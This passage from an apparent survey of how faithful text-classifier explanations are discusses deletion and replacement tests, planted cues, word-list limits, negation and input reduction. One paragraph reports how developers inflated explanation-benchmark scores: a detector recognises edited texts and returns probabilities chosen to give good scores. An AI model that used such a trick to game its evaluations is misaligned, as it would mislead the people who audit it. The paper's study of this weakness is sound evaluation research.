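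*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the usual objection needs a better justification. It points out that when we replace words and nothing else, the replacement must be what changed a particular trained model's output. But readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. If the model never saw edited texts in training, its response to them depends partly on its random starting values and on settings unrelated to the task.

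One test of a word's importance replaces the word with a mask token and compares the model's outputs before and after. If the model was trained only to classify single words as positive or negative, it never learned what to do with a mask token alone. The second output is therefore more or less arbitrary, and every importance score depends on it.

Hase and colleagues propose making edited texts familiar to the model by training on them. They paired each training text with a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six collections. The models were then much more robust to missing words, and explanation scores changed a great deal. For yes-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations found fell from 0.73 to 0.48.

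Hase and colleagues take such drops as a sign that unnatural inputs had made the earlier scores too easy to raise. That probably explains part of the drop. But a model trained to classify texts from a few random words may also have learned to use more of the clues in a text, so it may actually depend less on any particular group of words.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, hid a varying share of the words, from none to all, in half of the training texts. They then used a statistical test to check whether the model's internal vectors for the edited test texts looked unusual. After each round of removal, they recalculated the importance of the remaining words, because a word can become important once its substitutes are gone.

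An older remedy is to remove the supposedly important words from all texts and train a new model. Madsen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, that the pattern of missing words can give away the correct class, and that the result describes the new model rather than the original. The last objection also applies to their own method and that of Hase and colleagues. Both work only if we can choose how to train the model, so neither can test a classifier already in use without changing it.

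The objection is weaker for RepSet when a test deletes only a few words. RepSet ignores word order, so a sports article missing a few words is like any other slightly shorter article. This reasoning doesn't extend to sufficiency tests, which delete most of the article.

### Replacing words, and comparing with random ones

Replacing words keeps the text at its original length. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared deleting words with replacing them with words from other texts, excluding words that strongly suggest a class. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random groups of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random groups that preserved less of the prediction than the explanation's words did.

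In one example, a model assigns the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for empty text. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a probability of 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction, and the win rate is 92%. If other words replace the deleted ones, the two words preserve only 39%, and the win rate falls to 68%.

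Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient explanations for seven language models on four English tasks. In the deletion tests, 18 of the 56 combinations of explanation type, model and task had a win rate below 50% against the random groups. They describe these explanations as worse than random, but 16 of the 18 had win rates between 40% and 50%, so "no better than random" is a fairer description of most of them.

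Switching from deletion to replacement also changed the verdict on attention explanations in 5 of 28 cases. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very odd text. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend reporting results for both methods. They also found no detectable correlation between win rates and how well the explanations matched the words people had marked as important.

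One method in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) makes replacements more realistic by using a neural network to generate complete texts that lie between the original and similar texts from the other class. But the explanations depended strongly on this network, which is itself hard to interpret. The paper's alternative method edits existing texts word by word, guided by which words usually occur next to each other. Both methods may change several words at once, so separating the effects of those words takes many edited texts.

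Deletion tests also favour explanations made by deletion. *PLEX*, by Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), is a network that learns to predict the importance scores of LIME and of SHAP, another method based on removing words. Removing its top words lowered accuracy about as much as removing those of LIME and SHAP, as we would expect if it imitates them well. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method which directly measures the effect of blanking out a word should in theory do best on such tests. The paper counts how often the predicted class changes instead of measuring the change in probability, which may reduce this advantage. A nearest-word list is not made by deleting words, so a good result in a deletion test is more impressive for it than for LIME.

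Different versions of the test can disagree. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searched directly for explanations with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These explanations also did well on most of four related measures, but a random ranking of the words did best on one of the four.

Developers can manipulate the scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a detector that recognises edited texts and gives them whatever probabilities produce the best scores. For film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the predictions for normal texts. Even the score for random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65. An outside auditor should therefore use edited texts that are hard to tell from real ones.

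### Planting a known cue

Nobody knows for certain which words a neural network relies on when it is trained on real data. We can get around this by adding our own cue to the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented words into copies of real texts and let these words determine the class. The copies made the data 20% larger.

The tests used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, a single invented word stood for each class. In the second, that word counted only if another invented word was also present. In the third, two invented words appeared together and their order determined the class.

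Two checks confirm that the model uses the cue. The model must be almost perfectly accurate on new texts that contain the cue, and a model trained on the original data must do no better than guessing on the same texts. Both conditions held. The models with planted cues were at least 99.7% accurate, and the models trained on the original data were 50% accurate.

Bastings and colleagues then checked whether each method ranked the cue highest. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked words that belonged to the cue in short film reviews, counting the top word for the single-word cue and the top two for the ordered pair.

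| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 95 | 51 | 99 | 100 |
| Mean of the gradient | 28 | 28 | 41 | 42 |
| Gradient times word vector | 100 | 92 | 29 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| LIME | 100 | 85 | 98 | 77 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each gradient to a single number. For BERT, one finds nearly every cue and the other finds fewer than half. The third method multiplies the gradient by the word's vector and is excellent for the LSTM but poor for BERT. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank text to the real one. For the ordered pair in BERT, changing only the blank text changed the result from 71% to 14%.

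The gradient-length method found 95% of the single words in the LSTM but only 51% of the words in pairs, about what it would score if it always found just one word of each pair. It also did worse on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, where it found only 37% of the single words in the LSTM.

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) looked for planted pairs in a whole collection. It grouped texts by their important words, and the groups revealed the planted rule. This method is closer to how a word list for a class has to work, because nobody needs to know in advance which texts contain the cue.

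The same test would work for nearest-word lists. We could insert "teapot" into copies of some sports articles and label them all as cricket, insert "lantern" into others and label those as football, and train RepSet on the result. After the two checks, we would look for "teapot" among the words nearest to the hidden sets that favour cricket. Readers wouldn't expect "teapot" on a cricket list, so the explanation couldn't pass just by matching their expectations.

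If the lists left out the planted word "teapot", we would know that they can miss a word that decides the class. We would learn less if they included it, because a planted cue indicates the class far more reliably than the clues in ordinary text do. Bastings and colleagues found that a method that works for one model and one kind of cue may fail for another. Madsen and colleagues also object that results from a model trained on altered data do not necessarily apply to the model we want to explain.

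### Predicting the model's output from the words

If a list really captures what drives a class, we should be able to use it to predict the model's answers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, tried this with keywords drawn from a whole collection. They trained networks on news articles from five sections and on reviews of films and beauty products. The importance of a word for a class is

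(total attention to the word in texts that the model assigns to the class) / (number of occurrences in all training texts + 1,000)

If a word occurs 200 times and receives a total attention of 60 in the texts assigned to business, its importance for business is 60 / (200 + 1,000) = 0.05. Adding 1,000 to the word's count keeps very rare words from ranking too high.

Some of the keywords reflect quirks in the data. "Boston" and "massachusetts" are among the top words for business news because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. The numbers 7, 8 and 9 are among the top words for positive film reviews because many reviewers state their rating out of ten. A reader who judged the keywords only by how plausible they seemed might have dismissed these.

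To check the keywords, Shi and colleagues built a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the words of a text as independent pieces of evidence. For each new text, it takes the five words with the highest attention weights in the network, adds a constant to each word's importance for a class and multiplies the results. It predicts the class with the highest product. Its predictions matched the network's on 84% of the news articles, 85% to 86% of the film reviews and about 85% of the product reviews.

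Two accurate classifiers often agree even if they work differently, because both are usually right. Agreement is more informative when the network is wrong, since a classifier that always gave the correct label would never agree with it then. We can calculate the rate of agreement in these cases from the published percentages for one of the networks. When it misclassified a film review, the naive Bayes classifier made the same mistake about 68% of the time. For news articles the figure was about 53%, even though there were four classes to choose from. So the naive Bayes classifier's predictions follow the network's and not only the correct labels.

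The check by Shi and colleagues needs more than the published list of twenty keywords per class. It needs the network's attention weights for every new text to choose the five words, and it uses importance scores for the entire vocabulary. It would also succeed just as well with a word that merely accompanies the real cause, so it doesn't establish that the relation between keywords and predictions is causal, as Shi and colleagues claim. If "boston" always appears next to "globe", either word predicts the business class, even if the network reacts to only one of them. Deleting each word separately would show which one affects the prediction.

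Rules can contain more information than a list of words. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) describes a network trained on internet posts about space, medicine, electronics and cryptography, and if-then rules learned to reproduce its answers. The rules achieved an average F1 score of 0.80. When they assigned a post to a class, they matched the network's answer 95% of the time on average, but they found only 69% of the posts that the network had put in that class. Space was the easiest class, because single words often identify it.

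The rules for electronics also depend on which words are missing. One requires a text to contain "used" but not "key" or "medication", which helps to rule out cryptography and medicine. A list of words near the electronics class would not contain "medication", even though its absence is part of the rule.

The score of 0.80 is probably somewhat too high, because Sushil and colleagues ran the rule learner many times with different settings and kept the best result for each class. Scores typically varied by 10 to 18 percentage points between runs. The rules also use the sign of the network's gradient for each word present, so, like the naive Bayes check, they can't be applied without the network.

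A stricter test would have a person or a simple program predict the model's labels for new texts using only the word lists. People can recognise a cricket article without the lists, so we would have to compare their predictions with and without them, and include many texts that the model gets wrong. As a further control, other participants could receive the lists of a model trained on shuffled labels.

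### The minimum evidence for "these words drive this class"

No single test is enough, but a few inexpensive ones can support the claim together:

1. The score of every listed word on its own, for the class and its closest rival. For models that can't handle one-word texts, adding the word to many short, neutral texts can take the place of this step.
2. The number of test texts in which each listed word occurs.
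3. The change in the class score, relative to the closest rival, when we remove the listed words from those texts, both one at a time and all together. Removing equally many random words of similar frequency from the same texts must have a clearly smaller effect.
4. The same comparison with replacement instead of deletion. If the two disagree, the claim is uncertain.

All four tests should use texts that were not used to make the list, and the results should cover every listed word. If "batsman" passes and "playing" fails, the claim holds only for "batsman".

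Stronger claims need further tests. Before saying that these are the main words behind a class, we would also have to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, from the list. To show that the method would have revealed an unexpected word, we would need to train the same kind of model to rely on a planted cue and check that the method finds it.

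## What a list of single words leaves out

A list can pass all of these tests and still miss something the model depends on. For example, "good" may raise the positive score in most reviews, while the score for "not good" depends on how the two words combine. So the fifth premise, that single words are enough to describe what the model uses, can fail even when the other four hold.

### Two problems with "not good"

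Suppose a model adds up one number per word, with 2 for "good" and −1 for "not". It gives "not good" a score of 1 and wrongly treats it as praise. A word list with "good" at the top would still be faithful to the model, which counts "good" as praise wherever it occurs. Neither choosing other numbers nor averaging word vectors can solve the problem, because "not" would have to count against praise in "not good" and towards it in "not bad".

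A second model might classify both phrases correctly and still have "good" at the top of its list. Only its explanation would need fixing, because the list leaves out how "not" changes the effect of "good". Someone who sees only the two lists can't tell which model classifies the phrases correctly.

### Words that compete for a hidden vector

Combinations of words matter even in RepSet, which ignores word order, because each hidden vector can pair with only one word. Suppose a hidden set has a single vector and an output weight of 0.5 for cricket. The vector has a value of 5 with "batsman" and 4 with "batter". Alone, "batsman" adds 2.5 to the cricket score and "batter" adds 2. Together they add only 2.5, because the vector pairs with "batsman" and "batter" stays unpaired.

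With several hidden sets, this competition can even produce the right scores for negated phrases. Suppose "good" is at (3, 2, 0, 0), "bad" at (0, 0, 3, 2) and "not" at (3, 0, 3, 0). Each of four hidden sets contains one vector, which picks out one of the four numbers. The sets' output weights for the positive class are 1, −1, −1 and 1, there are no biases, and a score above zero means "positive".

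| Document | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| not | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| not good | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| not bad | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

On its own, "good" adds 3 through set 1 and subtracts 2 through set 2. If the document already contains "not", another vector in set 1 has the same value, so "good" adds nothing there but still subtracts 2 through set 2. The model classifies both negated phrases correctly.

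Neither a nearest-word lookup nor a test of single words would reveal this. The nearest word is "good" for sets 1 and 2 and "bad" for sets 3 and 4, and "not" alone scores 0. The model still ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", which contain the same words, both score 0.

The example shows what the design allows but isn't evidence of what trained models do. Skianis and colleagues removed very common words before training. These probably included "not", in which case their models never received it.

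### Phrases and word order

Convolutional networks, the type that Arras and colleagues trained, respond to short phrases. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) trained such networks on reviews of films, electronics and local businesses and examined them in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. Each learned feature, or filter, has a separate vector for each of the two to four words it covers, so its value for a phrase is the sum of one dot product per word.

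One filter in the electronics model gives "is surprisingly good" a value of 2.3 + 4.32 + 2.8 = 9.42 and "is not good" a value of 2.3 − 3.4 + 2.8 = 1.7. Only the highest value in a review counts, and some other phrase usually has a higher value than "is not good". A list of nearest words would leave out "not", because its dot product with the filter is strongly negative.

The words that score highest for a filter individually may also be missing from the real phrases that score highest. For another filter, Jacovi and colleagues listed the seven highest-scoring words for each of its three positions and the seven highest-scoring real phrases. Only four of the 21 words, "works", "holding", "perfect" and "invaluable", occurred at their positions in those phrases. The others included "crt", "dhcp" and "england". If a word like "crt" rarely appears next to other high-scoring words, phrases containing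 it rarely have the highest score in a text, so training does little to correct the word's score. On average, the best real phrase scored 30% less than the best combination of individually chosen words.

A single filter can also detect unrelated phrases. One filter that counted towards classifying a business review as positive responded to phrases such as "was super intriguing", but also to "go wrong". Reviewers mostly wrote that you "can't go wrong" with a place, so the phrase usually signalled praise, but "wrong" would look like a mistake on a list of single words.

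Short filters cannot cover longer constructions. *DoLFIn* (Le and Zuidema, 2020) gives the example "This film would be wonderful, if the beginning wasn't so boring". A method that highlights important words might mark both "wonderful" and "boring", but it would not explain how the whole sentence expresses disappointment. The two words are six positions apart, so a four-word filter cannot cover both.

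Transformers can combine words from anywhere in a text, but they do not always use word order when they should. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One of their tests, HANS, consists of pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the sentences share their words but the second may not follow. BERT was right about 52% of the time and RoBERTa about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT had apparently learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. No entry in a vocabulary means "these sentences share their words", so a nearest-word lookup could never return this cue.

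### Length, formatting and absence

A classifier can also use a text's length or layout. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such cues by having a language model write small programs that check any text for a yes-or-no property, such as whether it exceeds a certain length. They ran the programs on RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers that people preferred or rejected. In one part of the collection, nine of the ten patterns most closely linked to the judgements were mostly about length and formatting, and none of the nine concerned particular words. They did not test any model on these data, so the result shows only that the cues were available for a model to learn.

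RepSet's class scores can depend on document length. Adding a word to a document never lowers a matching value and often raises it, so long articles tend to have high values for every hidden set. If most of a class's output weights are positive, extra words can raise its score whatever they are about. We could check for this by adding words unrelated to any class.

A classifier can also choose a class because features are absent. Le and Zuidema built a classifier with 20 learned features that sorts questions into six types. For each feature, they took the questions in which it was active and computed what share the model assigned to each type. No feature had a high share for the abbreviation type, so they suggest that the model chooses this type when all features are absent. But the shares could also be low because fewer than 2% of the questions in this collection are about abbreviations.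 A feature could make that answer ten times as likely and still have a share below 20%.

When a document matches no hidden vector, RepSet assigns it to the class with the largest bias. Publishing an empty document's scores alongside the word lists would reveal this default.

### Correct words with hidden reasons

Readers of a faithful list may still not know why a word is on it. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a linear bag-of-words classifier on 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels. One of the strongest signs of a fake was the word "Chicago", probably because people who invent reviews tend to give the hotel's full name and city. For hotels in other cities, the names of those cities were among the strongest signs of a fake.

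Qu and colleagues showed eight people the classifier's answers with the important words highlighted. All eight were confused, and many made up reasons that had no basis in how the classifier worked. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) reports a similar study with product reviews, where "problems" predicts praise and "fit" predicts complaint. Participants could tell which class a word predicted once they saw how often it occurred in each. Seeing examples and typical contexts helped them explain why the word predicted that class.

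Some words predict a class only because of how people created the data. In the sentence pairs that Ravuru and Srivastava used, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. Researchers attribute this to the sentence writers, who often produced a contradiction by adding a negation. A list that includes "never" may correctly show that the model uses the word, but not whether it should, which depends on whether the association would hold outside these data.

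An association in the data also doesn't prove that the model learned it. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct answer the same, then measured how far the model's probability for the associated class fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio was 10, far above that of "never" alone. The rewriting can also change other things, so the measured effects are probably too large for some patterns.

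On film reviews, the same procedure found no reliance on any of the 13 word patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise are part of the task. But the rewritten review has to stay positive, so "wonderful" can disappear only if something equally positive remains. The result means the model doesn't depend on that exact word, but "wonderful" could still belong on a list of words that raise the positive score.

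Short lists can leave out the most worrying words. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the ten single words most strongly linked to a label were all insults. UNMASK's ten patterns included terms for six of the eight religious, ethnic and other groups in the data, and both models relied on these terms. They should not, because mentioning a group is not toxic. The terms are single words and could have been on the first list, but the insults presumably had stronger links to a label.

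This difference affected attempts to correct the models. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on data balanced with respect to the cues they had found. Accuracy for the group the model handled worst rose from 59% to 72% with UNMASK's patterns and to 65% with the insults. But with a different correction method, accuracy was higher with the insults (69%) than with UNMASK's patterns (66%).

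### Cues that nobody suspects

Readers can check a list for a false cue they already suspect, but a cue they haven't thought of is harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the model switch to that class more than 85% of the time.

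About 200 people then judged whether a model that recognises dog breeds was fit for use. Some saw heat maps of the important parts of each image, some saw how much the model depended on named concepts, some saw the most influential training images, and a control group saw only the predictions. Only one randomly chosen group was warned about possible false cues. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that the model relied on a false cue. With the warning, only the concepts helped, and only for visible cues. The heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

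*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective after all, and proposes a measure for directly comparing different types. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, users still have to notice it.

A word list can reveal a false cue that appears in none of the texts the reader has at hand, because the lookup searches the whole vocabulary, whereas a heat map can't reveal a hospital tag if none of the images has one. But the reader must still recognise the word as a false cue. An invented word planted in the training data would stand out in a list of cricket words, but "recently", one of the signs of a fake hotel review, probably would not. A fair test would plant ordinary words and show the lists to people who don't know that anything is wrong.

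### Predictions that survive on meaningless words

The words that are enough for a model to make a prediction can be quite different from those a person would need. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed this with input reduction, which repeatedly estimates each word's importance and deletes the least important one for as long as the model's answer stays the same.

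Feng and colleagues gave a model a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they shortened the question to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. They left the paragraph intact, so the model may have picked out the most likely answer without much help from the question.

The table shows the average number of words left in three tasks. In each task, Feng and colleagues shortened only one part of the input, either the question or the second sentence.

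| Task | Words left | Words left after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| Does the second sentence follow? | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| Questions about an image | 2.30 | 2.87 |

People did much worse on the shortened inputs. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the image questions from 76% to 41%. When they compared a shortened input with one that had the same number of words deleted at random, they chose each almost equally often.

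The last column comes from models that Feng and colleagues trained further to be uncertain about shortened inputs. This training also maximised the entropy of the predicted probabilities on those inputs, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The models then needed more words, though still few.

These results describe networks from 2018, before the pre-trained language models behind most current text classifiers. Newer models still have the general weakness, as BERT's and RoBERTa's reliance on shared words shows, but it is less severe in RoBERTa. Basu and Chakraborty found that random words sometimes preserved a prediction as well as the supposedly important ones, but their tests kept a fifth of each text, so they provide little evidence about inputs of one or two words. A classifier with fixed classes has to choose one, whereas a chatbot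 can reply that a question is incomplete, so it is worth running input reduction on any classifier before trusting its explanations.

### Phrases, patterns, topics and concepts

Several kinds of explanation go beyond single words, and each fills different gaps.

| Explanation | What it can add | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases | Negation and word order over a few words | Distant connections, length, absence |
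| Patterns written as programs | Length, formatting, shared words, absence | Style and meaning that are hard to program |
| Topics | Cues spread over many words, mixed opinions | How words combine within a sentence |
| Named concepts | Any property with a name, including style | Properties that nobody thought to name |

For convolutional networks, phrases can explain a prediction exactly. *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits each phrase with the filters for which it has the highest value and multiplies those values by the output weights. If no phrases tie, the results add up to the class score minus the bias. The method then divides each phrase's share among its words. For "is not good" in the filter above, "is" would get 135% of the value, "not" −200% and "good" 165%. These figures show the conflict between "not" and "good",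 which a single value for the phrase would hide.

Topics suit longer texts better than single words do. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, Gui and He, 2022) presents HINT, a network that assigns each sentence a topic and a class, then combines sentences with similar topics. In one negative film review, the first three sentences attack the film and the fourth praises its soundtrack. A word list would mix "junk" and "terrible" with "wonderful", while HINT shows that the praise concerns a separate and less important topic.

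HINT was also accurate, classifying 89.1% of film reviews correctly, compared with 87.6% for BERT. Deleting the 60 words it ranked highest lowered accuracy by 4.6%, compared with 2.3% for the words chosen by VMASK, a model that learns to hide unimportant words. The deleted words included "scripts" and "mysteries", which express no opinion. Yan and colleagues suggest that such words matter because they identify topics that reviewers tend to like or dislike. They do not compare these results with the effect of deleting random words of similar frequency.

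Three evaluators rated HINT's explanations 4.28 out of 5 for faithfulness and VMASK's 4.06. Since these are people's judgements, they measure plausibility more than faithfulness. HINT also presents its topics as clouds of words, which readers have to interpret much as they would a nearest-word list.

Concept-based models calculate a class score as a weighted sum of named properties. *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models* (Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "whiskers" and "pointy ears" count towards "cat". The sum is easy to check, but the model also has to measure each property correctly.

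Qu and colleagues asked language models why words such as "Chicago" might indicate fake reviews and collected nine patterns, including the use of prominent place and brand names. In a study with 220 people, those who saw the patterns were better at spotting fake reviews on their own than those who saw only the words.

They also used the patterns as features for a classifier. To score a review on a pattern, they prompted a language model to write a review that fits the pattern and measured the probability it assigned to the actual review. They trained the classifier on reviews of Chicago hotels and tested it on reviews of hotels in three other cities.

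| Features | Accuracy (%) | F1 score for fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0 | 0.70 |
| Patterns | 71.7 | 0.75 |
| Both | 77.9 | 0.75 |

Using the patterns caught more of the fake reviews than using the words, but it also produced more false alarms, which lowered accuracy. It is also unclear how well the features measure what their names suggest. The probability of a review is a product with one factor per word, so it shrinks as the review gets longer, whichever pattern the language model is given. Some of the classifier's success may therefore come from review length.
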